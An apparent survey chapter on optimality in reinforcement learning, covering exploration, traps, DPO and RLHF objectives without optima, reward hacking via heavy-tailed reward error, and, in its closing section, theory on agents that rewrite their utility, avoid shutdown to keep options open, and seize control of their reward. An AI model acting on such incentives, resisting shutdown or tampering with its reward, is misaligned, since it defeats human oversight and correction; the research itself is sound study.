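Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, turn this idea into a general agent called Inq. Inq has a prior over all computable environments, including random ones, and considers "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to maximize what it would learn. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step. It decides at every step whether to continue, because an agent committed to long expeditions would have a large gap each time it began one. Its prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring tends to zero.

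Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in every computable environment if its horizon is bounded. A horizon is bounded if, for every ε > 0, some fixed number of steps always carries all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight, as with geometric discounting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no policy can achieve this optimality with an unbounded horizon, but they leave the question open. Inq is not computable, and they note that no computable policy, even a randomised one, can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

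### Discount functions that look further and further ahead

Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly asymptotically optimal policy for deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. The agent lists these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step n, it also starts a burst of about log n random actions with probability 1/n. With natural logarithms, the bursts take up only about 100 of the first million steps. But they eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, so the agent almost surely discovers any mistake in its model that repeatedly reduces its reward.

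With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy meets even this weaker standard. At step t, half of the remaining weight lies at step 2t or later, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Suppose going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 1/4, but going down at every step from some step t to step 2t might unlock a reward of 1. If the agent tries this infinitely often and no such reward exists, its average gap keeps returning to at least 1/64. If it eventually stops trying, then in an environment that offers the reward only after that time, its gap stays at 1/8 or more. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to every discount function whose horizon does not become negligible relative to the agent's age.

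Randomisation helps here too. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent that draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows an optimal policy for that environment for one horizon, and then draws again. For any countable class and any weights with a finite sum, the agent's *expected* gap tends to zero in every environment of the class. This does not imply that the gap itself tends to zero with probability 1.

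### Traps

Asymptotic optimality does not account for the reward the agent loses while it learns. Regret measures this loss. It is the expected total undiscounted reward that the best policy for the environment earns over T steps, minus the agent's own.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1/2 per step outside a one-way door. Once it goes through, the reward is 1 at every step in the first environment and 0 at every step in the second. The agent's history outside the door is the same in both environments, so it spends the same number N of the first T steps there. Its regret is then N/2 in the first environment and (T − N)/2 in the second. These add up to T/2 whatever the agent does, so its regret is at least T/4 in one of the two environments.

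| Policy | Regret if the door leads to 1 | Regret if the door leads to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 0 | T/2 |
| Never enter | T/2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once, then enter at once or never | T/4 | T/4 |

*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) describes a version in which the agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to a reward of 0. If each door is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm has an expected regret below T/2 over T steps.

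However, entering the one-way door immediately is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments. Once the agent is inside, no policy can do better than the agent's, so the gap is zero even if the agent earns nothing. Never entering does not qualify, because the gap in the first environment is always 1/2.

Any asymptotically optimal agent must enter eventually. If it had a positive probability of never entering, after waiting long enough it would be almost certain to stay outside forever, and its gap in the first environment would be close to 1/2. It therefore enters with probability 1 in the second environment too. *AIXIjs* (2017) makes the same point about uncertain environments with traps in general. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) develop it into a warning about safety in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

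Some definitions of regret have the same flaw. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) criticises definitions that compare the agent with a better policy only along the agent's own sequence of states. Under these definitions, an agent that has entered a trap counts as successful.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) applies the two-environment argument to planners that learn to predict only the average next state. A risky crossing can have the same average result in two environments even when it can trap the agent in only one. Such a planner chooses between the crossing and a safe detour the same way in both environments, so it loses time in at least one. More data would not help, because its predicted averages are already correct.

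Regret can stay small if mistakes are reversible. If the agent could return through the door in ten steps without reward, it could go in, look and come back. Its regret would then be 5.5 in the second environment and zero in the first, however large T is. Leike and colleagues prove that their agent's regret grows more slowly than T if the environment is recoverable and the discount function meets some mild conditions. Roughly, an environment is recoverable if past mistakes eventually stop limiting what the agent can achieve. For MDPs, a common assumption of this kind is that every state can be reached from every other under some policy.

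### Priors that make an optimal agent behave badly

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI has an optimal policy under any prior. But Leike and Hutter show that some priors make this policy almost as bad as one likes, even though they give every environment in the class a positive weight.

Choose any computable policy π, such as one that always does the same thing. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π but pays 0 forever after its first deviation. The new mixture is

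ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give its percepts the same probabilities, so its observations can't change their relative weights, which stay at 1 to ε. If the agent deviates, it expects no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). Following π is worth as much under ξ′ as under ξ. The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, it deviates only if the reward it expects from following π falls to 1% of the maximum or less.

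Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI with such a prior may predict only every third bit correctly, while random guessing would get half right. More generally, for every computable policy and every ε there is a prior under which AIXI's value at the start is within ε of that policy's value in *every* environment.

Pareto optimality does not rule out bad policies either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good in every environment and better in at least one. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. If another policy does better in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. The class also contains an environment that produces this history, then gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after the other's.

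The dogmatic prior works because the agent avoids risking an irreversible loss. An agent that maximizes only its next reward ignores later losses, and AIXI with a one-step horizon does learn to predict sequences. In MDPs where the agent can always recover, a Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows without bound.

### Optimal policies learn whatever is learnable

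A similar positive result holds for any countable class that some agent can learn. Infra-Bayesianism extends this result from single environments to crisp causal laws. Regret under a law is the highest worst-case value any policy can achieve under it, minus the agent's own worst-case value. Values are discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

A family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, learns a class of laws if its regret under every law tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The class is learnable if such a family exists. Now take any prior that gives every law a positive weight and, for each γ, a policy that maximises the weighted average of the worst-case values. Such a policy exists by the continuity argument for infra-Bayesian agents. If the class is learnable, these optimal policies learn it:

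1. *The learning family has a small average regret.* For any ε, finitely many laws carry all but ε/2 of the prior weight. For γ close enough to 1, the family's regret under each of them is below ε/2. The other laws add at most ε/2 to the average, because no regret exceeds 1.
2. *The optimal policies do at least as well on average.* The best possible value under each law does not depend on the agent's policy, so maximising average value is the same as minimising average regret.
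3. *A small average leaves no room for a large regret.* Regret is never negative, so the regret under a law with weight w is at most the average regret divided by w. It therefore also tends to 0.

If a law has weight 0.001, for example, an average regret of 0.00001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.01 under that law.

Dogmatic priors do not contradict this theorem, because the class of all computable environments is not learnable. It contains pairs like the two environments with the one-way door, where the scaled regret is at least 1/4 in one of them for every γ.

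### How fast an agent can learn a set of possibilities

The theorem gives no rate of learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) derives rates for an agent that faces the same kind of decision over T rounds. In each round, the agent chooses an action, receives an observation and calculates a reward between 0 and 1 by a known rule. Each hypothesis gives a credal set over observations for every action. Nature may choose any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

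The bounds assume that at least one hypothesis in the class is true, meaning that nature's choices always stay within the hypothesis's sets. The hypothesis does not have to describe how nature chooses within those sets. Regret is T times the best reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees, minus the agent's expected total reward. If the best guarantee is 0.7 per round, an agent that earns 0.7 per round has no regret, even if nature's actual choices made 0.8 possible.

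These assumptions exclude permanent traps because the same guarantee is available in every round. A round can also be an episode of many steps, and a mistake can then ruin that episode but not the next one.

Appel and Kosoy bound the regret of their algorithm by

2T · D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total error of the agent's estimates, α limits how far they overstate its rewards, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. D(ε) is roughly the loss per round that the agent may have to accept under hypotheses it can barely distinguish from its current estimate. If D(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε and the estimates are good, regret grows roughly like √T. If D(ε) shrinks like √ε, the bound grows roughly like T^(3/4). If D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

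For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the resulting bound is of the order of H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. It requires that nature always has some permitted behaviour that limits the expected reward for the rest of the episode to 1. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, the new bound is about 158√T if we ignore constants and logarithms. The agent can't lose more than 1 per episode, so the bound is informative only after about 25,000 episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound on the average loss per episode.

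Appel and Kosoy do not address how much computation such learning needs, and their algorithm for robust MDPs is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for a simpler case, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. In their problem, actions lie in one ball and outcomes in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome with linear equations. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which this rate is the best possible. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard.

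## Optima that training can approach but not reach

Training adjusts the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, so it can produce only policies that the model can represent. This set may lack an optimal policy even when the set of all policies contains one.

### Policies that never become certain

Most networks that choose among discrete actions give each action a score, or logit. The softmax function then makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, so every action has a positive probability. Suppose there are two actions, A, which gives a reward of 1, and B, which gives 0, and let θ be the logit of A minus the logit of B. The agent takes A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is also its expected reward. The optimal policy is to always take A, but no finite θ produces it, because σ(θ) approaches 1 as θ grows without reaching it.

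Gradient ascent increases θ in proportion to the slope of σ, which flattens as θ grows. In continuous time, θ grows at the rate σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). Starting from θ = 0, it therefore reaches a given value at time t = e^θ + 2θ − e^(−θ). The first term soon dominates, so θ grows like log t and the shortfall from the optimum shrinks like 1/t:

| Chance of taking B | θ | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 13 |
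| 0.01 | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,017 |

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the shortfall after t training steps shrinks like 1/t, and no faster, in every finite discounted MDP. The proof assumes exact gradients, a separate logit for each action in each state, and a positive probability of starting in each state. The constant in the upper bound depends heavily on where training starts. In one of the paper's examples, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With initial probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, training first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

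A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the expected reward. In the two-action example, the slope of the new objective is σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ))(1 − τθ), so the optimum is at θ = 1/τ. The bonus restores an optimum but changes which policy is optimal. The optimal agent now takes B 0.7% of the time with τ = 0.2 and 0.0045% of the time with τ = 0.1.

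Mei and colleagues prove that training converges to the new optimum exponentially fast, but the rate can be very low when τ is small. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, the remaining distance to the optimum eventually shrinks by a factor of e every 220,000 units of time. Over that time, training without the bonus would have reduced the chance of taking B to a tenth of its value at the regularised optimum.

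*Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) therefore reduces τ during training and proves that the policy then converges to the true optimum. In the best case, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the optimum is proportional to 1/ε, again the 1/t rate.

### Preferences that nobody contradicts

Developers often train language models on human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It compares the trained policy π with a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this training, through the margin

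Δ = log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)],

and minimises the loss −log σ(βΔ), where β is a positive constant.

If raters prefer the first of two responses with probability p, the average loss is lowest when the margin Δ satisfies βΔ = log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, this margin is 13.9. If raters always prefer the first response, then p = 1 and the loss keeps falling towards 0 as the margin grows, so no finite margin attains the infimum.

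*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that when raters always prefer one response to another, DPO's optimal policy gives the rejected response probability zero. An uncontradicted preference implies an infinite difference in reward, so this happens however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which β sets. Small samples make such preferences likely even when opinions differ. If 80% of people prefer a response, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer it 51% of the time.

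Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this because its reward model usually underfits the data and so assigns finite rewards. They propose IPO, an alternative to DPO that minimises (Δ − 1/(2β))² for each pair. With β = 0.1, the target margin is 5, even if the raters are unanimous.

The margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less likely. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the loss approaches its infimum as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever positive probability the chosen response has. Suppose the reference policy gives each response probability 0.01, and training lowers the chosen response's probability tenfold, to 0.001, and the rejected response's to 10⁻⁸. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.27.

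Some results do not require the loss to have a minimiser. *Mind the Gap* (2026) considers a finite set of preferences that some setting of the model ranks correctly. Scaling up the logits then pushes every margin past any threshold, and the paper uses this to prove that minimising the DPO loss leads to correct rankings. Other proofs do need a minimiser. *FestDPO* (2026), which adapts DPO to generators that produce their output in a few steps, assumes that the DPO loss has one and that, at any given distance from it, the loss exceeds its minimum by a fixed amount. This assumption can fail when no preferences are contradicted and the parameters can grow without limit.

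### When the stopping time chooses the policy

If a loss has no minimiser, the final policy depends on when training stops. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively ends once the slope of the loss with respect to the margin falls below some tolerance δ. The final margin is then

Δ = (1/β) log(β/δ − 1).

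With β = 0.1, tolerances of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 give margins of 46, 69 and 92, so each tenfold reduction in the tolerance multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about ten billion.

The formula also implies that the policy barely moves from the reference when β is at most 2δ, because the slope is already below the tolerance at the start. This contradicts the usual view that a smaller β lets the policy move further. When Kruzhilov trained a model with 4 billion parameters, the policy moved furthest at an intermediate β and hardly at all when β was very small.

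The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so it does not show how far the policy has moved from the reference. In one pair of runs with different values of β, the validation losses were nearly identical, but one policy was about three times as far from the reference as the other. Their win rates on an instruction-following benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov used only small models and trained only a small set of added weights, so larger models may behave differently.

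Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, measured what happens when DPO training continues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model. They did the same for two other losses, χPO and their own SquaredPO. These are the percentages of comparisons that each trained model won:

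| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass also became less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

These results show that DPO can be very sensitive to stopping time, but the missing minimiser cannot fully explain this. On an uncontradicted pair, the χPO and SquaredPO losses also approach zero only as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, so they have no minimiser either. Yet the models trained with these losses deteriorated much less. SquaredPO penalises changes in a response's probability more strongly as that probability falls. Pipano and colleagues believe this helps keep chosen responses from becoming ever less likely. They compared win rates on only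 one model and one dataset.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that stopping time matters for logistic regression, a simpler model that predicts one of two labels from a weighted sum of features. The paper studies the case in which the labels are noisy but there are enough features to fit every training example perfectly. The training loss then has no minimiser, and gradient descent increases the weights forever while their direction converges.

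If training stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. If it continues indefinitely, the expected loss on new data grows without bound, and the predicted probabilities remain wrong by at least a fixed amount. The right stopping time depends on the true weights, which the learner does not know. A penalty on the squared size of the weights restores a unique minimiser. Wu and colleagues prove that stopping earlier has a similar effect to a stronger penalty. When the penalty is matched to the stopping time, the weights from the two methods point in directions at most 45 degrees apart and differ in size by a factor of at most about 3.4.

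DPO is a form of logistic regression if the policy's logits are weighted sums of fixed features, because the margin is then a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features. The weights therefore also diverge if the model can rank every pair correctly. But the comparison is only an analogy for language models, because they learn their features during training and the theorem about predictions assumes normally distributed features.

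### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

RLHF usually maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward model's score for a response. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under the new policy π, of the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y). The best policy gives each response y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. To see why, we can rewrite the objective as β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique optimum.

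This works only if Z is finite. Suppose the reference policy earns a reward of n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Then Z is the sum of (e^(1/β)/2)ⁿ, which is finite only if β is above 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. With β = 2, an optimal policy exists and has an average reward of about 5.7. With β = 1, a policy that always earns n incurs a penalty of n ln 2, or about 0.69n, so its net score is about 0.31n. This score grows without limit as n increases, so no policy is optimal.

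A stronger penalty fixes this example, but no penalty is strong enough if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Their construction makes very high rewards slightly more likely. Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1, so that its average is 2. We pick a threshold t, raise the probability of exceeding it to 10/t, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged:

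| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 22.0 | 0.082 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 22.0 | 0.0013 |

Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the average as large as we like, and the divergence still tends to zero as t grows. The supremum is therefore infinite for every β. Putting an upper bound on the divergence doesn't make the supremum finite either.

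Suppose the reward is a response's true usefulness plus an error, and only the error is heavy-tailed. A policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy can then earn enormous rewards from errors without being any more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They add that usefulness might grow without limit in other families of policies with very high rewards. Since there is no optimum, the objective does not determine which kind of policy training will find.

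They also prove a more optimistic result for the case where errors are independent of usefulness, both have light tails, and usefulness has no upper limit. As β tends to 0, the optimal policy's average usefulness grows without bound. For example, if usefulness and error both have a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, that average is 1/β. However, the theorem needs a stronger condition than light tails, because the reward in the 2⁻ⁿ example is light-tailed by their definition but has no optimal policy for β at or below 1.44. Tails thinner than every exponential, like those of the normal distribution, guarantee an optimal policy for every β.

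### What the reward models looked like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. Both models also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the units of text that language models process. The smaller model's scores were close to normal, while Starling's were harder to classify but consistent with light tails.

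Random samples provide little information about extremely rare texts, so the team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest Starling score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write that sequence. Producing it 1% of the time would raise a policy's average reward by about 0.02 but increase its KL divergence by 13.35.

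These measurements show no sign of catastrophic Goodhart. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The assumption that errors are independent of usefulness also looks false in practice. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which optimising a reward model too hard made responses worse, and think this probably happened because error and usefulness are connected.

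A language model with a limit on its output length has finitely many possible responses. The reward is therefore bounded, Z is finite and an optimal policy exists for every β > 0. But that policy may be no better than the ones in the theory's problem cases. Suppose one faulty response has a reward of 1,000, every other response has a reward of at most 10, and the reference policy produces the faulty response with probability one in a million. With β = 10, the optimal policy produces the faulty response almost every time.

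Designers can cap rewards at a lower level, but this changes the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would then ignore the difference between large and enormous losses. The cap must also apply to each individual reward. If we instead apply a bounded increasing function to the *average* reward and then subtract the KL divergence, no policy attains the supremum when rewards are heavy-tailed.

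### Discounts and time limits

Designers also add discounts and time limits to keep total rewards finite. These guarantee an optimal policy in a finite MDP, but that policy may not be the one the designer wanted. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step at normal speed. The agent can switch it to high speed, where it earns 2 per step for ten steps and then breaks for good. Without discounting or a time limit, never switching gives the highest long-run average reward.

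| Objective | Optimal time to switch | Value | Value of never switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | At once | 13.0 | 10 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Never | 100 | 100 |
| Total over 1,000 steps | Step 991 | 1,010 | 1,000 |

With γ = 0.9, the agent destroys the machine immediately. With a time limit of 1,000 steps, it does so just before the end, when breaking the machine no longer reduces its reward. If the real task continues after step 1,000, this policy is bad for the real task, even though training has correctly found the optimal policy for the time-limited one.

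Weakening such a term does not always restore the intended behaviour. In the softmax example, the optimal policy converges to always taking the better action as the entropy bonus tends to zero. But when discounting is added to the undiscounted button example, the optimal policies converge to never pressing as γ tends to 1.

### Finite machines

Computers store each parameter with a limited number of bits, so any network can represent only finitely many policies, and one of them is always optimal. Training may still not reach it in any reasonable time. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed value of σ(θ) rounds to exactly 1 once θ exceeds about 16.6. The two-action agent would need about 16 million units of time to reach that point, compared with about 1,000 to reduce the chance of the worse action to 0.1%. Finite precision therefore does not remove the problems of slow convergence, drift and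 sensitivity to stopping time.

The standard loss for classifiers and the DPO loss both approach 0 only as the correct answer's margin grows without limit. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that learning can stall when logits become so large that the computer rounds away part of the calculation, a problem known as softmax collapse. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) describes softmax collapse as a problem of overtraining.

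*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains how this can ruin a network that was still improving. Once the margin passes 16.6, the computed gradient for the correct answer is zero, while the gradients for the wrong answers remain positive. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which shrinks while the gradients are tiny. When some margins fall back below the threshold, the missing gradients suddenly return, and Adam divides them by the now very small average, producing a huge step.

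In one experiment, a small network was learning to compute a² + b² modulo 97. When its margins reached the threshold, its accuracy on new examples fell from 61% to 23%. Barron and colleagues then rewrote the loss in a mathematically equivalent form that avoids the rounding error, and accuracy rose smoothly to 85%.

They also tested weight decay, which stops the margin from growing forever by shrinking every parameter slightly at each step. It balances Adam's steps when the margin is near log(1/c), where c is the small constant Adam adds to its divisor. For c = 10⁻⁸, the predicted margin is 18.4, and the measured margin was 17.9. But the threshold for rounding error is 16.6, so with the standard form of the loss, training can still reach that threshold before the balance point.

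This is the most direct evidence linking an unattained optimum to a training failure, because changing only the arithmetic removed the failure. However, it comes from very small networks, and Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. The evidence from larger models is less direct. DPO's decline with longer training is well documented in one setting, but other losses that also lack a minimiser largely avoided that decline. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed no clear heavy tails.

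## Safety proofs that assume an optimal agent

Many theoretical results about AI safety have the form "an optimal agent does X", where X might be keeping its original goal or avoiding shutdown. If no optimal policy exists, such a theorem is vacuously true. For the undiscounted button that gives reward 1 − 1/t when first pressed at step t, we can prove both that every optimal agent presses it and that every optimal agent never presses it, because there are no optimal agents. If an optimal policy exists but the agent is only ε-optimal, the theorem does not apply to it, and the agent may not do X.

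### Free to do anything after 459 steps

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and scale values by 1 − γ so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. By the earlier bound, rewards after step t can then add at most γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, this bound falls to 0.01 after ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2 steps. An agent can therefore act optimally for 459 steps, which takes less than eight minutes at one action per second, then do anything from then on and still be 0.01-optimal.

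| γ | ε | Steps after which anything is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 459 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 688 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 46,050 |

Dividing ε by ten adds only about 229 steps at γ = 0.99, whereas dividing 1 − γ by ten multiplies the number of steps by ten.

We can close this loophole by requiring the agent to be ε-optimal after every history. Suppose violating X after some history lowers the agent's expected value by at least g. An agent that violates X there with probability p loses at least pg, so p is at most ε/g. With ε = 0.01 and g = 0.2, p is at most 5%. This bound is useful only if g is much larger than ε. Small risks can also accumulate. If such choices come 1,000 steps apart, discounting makes later losses almost irrelevant to the current choice, so the agent can take a risk of nearly 5% each time. Over 100 choices, it would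 then violate X at least once with a probability of about 99%.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study whether an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its original goal. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. What an optimal agent does depends on how it evaluates the future:

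| How the agent evaluates the future | What an optimal agent does |
|---|---|
| By whatever utility function it will have then | Gives itself a utility function that is always 1 |
| By its current utility function, ignoring how rewriting affects its later actions | Is indifferent to rewriting itself, so it may do so harmfully |
| By its current utility function, anticipating those effects | Makes only harmless changes |

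For example, a chess-playing agent might discover a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. An agent of the first type would use the command, but an agent of the third type would not, because its future self would then have no reason to win games.

The proof for the third type assumes that the agent assigns every percept a positive probability. Handing control to a policy that acted badly after some percept would therefore lower the agent's current expected utility, so it would not be optimal. The same argument applies at each later step.

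An optimal policy is not guaranteed to exist here, because there may be infinitely many policy names and therefore infinitely many actions. Everitt and colleagues first ignore the names. There are finitely many actions in the world and finitely many percepts, and utility is discounted, so an optimal way to act in the world exists by Lattimore and Hutter's compactness theorem. A policy that acts this way and always names itself as its successor is optimal in the full model. This policy may not have a name, because there are more policies than names, but they show that one can always be added. They point out that Bill Hibbard's earlier proof that an agent will not modify itself, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumes that an optimal policy exists.

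For ε-optimal agents, the theorem fails. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, observe that losing δ from step t onwards lowers the value at step 1 by only γᵗ⁻¹δ. An agent that is ε-optimal at the start can therefore choose successors that lose up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹ from step t onwards. Without the scaling by 1 − γ, an agent with γ = 0.99 can earn at most 100, and a tolerance of 0.01 becomes ε = 1:

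| Step | Largest possible expected loss from then on, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 2.7 |
| 201 | 7.5 |
| 301 | 20.4 |
| 401 | 55.7 |
| 460 | 100 |

The last row repeats the 459-step calculation. Tětek and colleagues prove that some agents come within a factor of γ of this bound. An agent that cannot modify itself and is ε-optimal after every history never loses more than ε. If the agent can modify itself, its successors need not be ε-optimal after every history.

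If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function, beliefs or discount factor is slightly wrong, self-modification does not increase its worst-case loss, though that loss can still be large. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the utility of each step causes a loss of at most 2 out of 100. For an error of 0.01 in the probabilities of each percept, the bound is 99.5, which is tight to within a factor of two.

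These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every ε-optimal agent deteriorates. They add that late losses are unimportant if the designers really want to maximise the discounted sum. The losses matter if the designers care about the distant future and discount only to make the problem tractable.

### Power-seeking in finite MDPs

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many finite MDPs, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose Pac-Man can either die immediately or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. If we assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, survival is optimal in four of the six possible assignments.

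The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. Under certain symmetry conditions, if one set contains a copy of the other, at least as many reorderings of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown typically leads to a single final state, while staying on can lead to many outcomes. So for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown.

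Every finite MDP has an optimal policy for every reward function, whether the agent maximises discounted or average reward, so the theorem is not vacuous. With infinitely many states, almost every reward function may lack one. Suppose an agent climbs an endless ladder and receives no reward until it settles permanently on some rung. We draw each rung's reward per step independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With probability 1, there are rungs with rewards arbitrarily close to 1 but none with a reward of exactly 1, so no policy has the highest long-run average and it is pointless to ask what is optimal for most reward functions.

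*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result holds for any agent, optimal or not, whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. Such agents include one that chooses randomly among outcomes above some threshold and one that always chooses the worst outcome. In the Pac-Man example, the agent that chooses the worst outcome dies only when death has utility 0, so it also survives in four of the six orders.

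The result also covers an agent that chooses randomly among all outcomes within ε of the best, but not an arbitrary ε-optimal agent. With ε = 5, an agent could choose death whenever death is worth 10 or 5. That would reverse the tendency to survive, because death has one of those values in four of the six orders. With ε below 5, the agent has to choose the best outcome, so it again survives in four orders.

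The shutdown result uses average reward, so the 459-step loophole does not apply to it. An agent that shuts itself down at step 460 loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. But an average-optimal agent can do anything for the first million steps, as long as it does nothing irreversible.

### Taking control of the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must infer its goal from the rewards people send it. The agent may conclude that its goal is the reward signal rather than whatever the people were rewarding. No observation can refute this, so the agent has an incentive to take control of the signal. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete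 people for resources such as energy.

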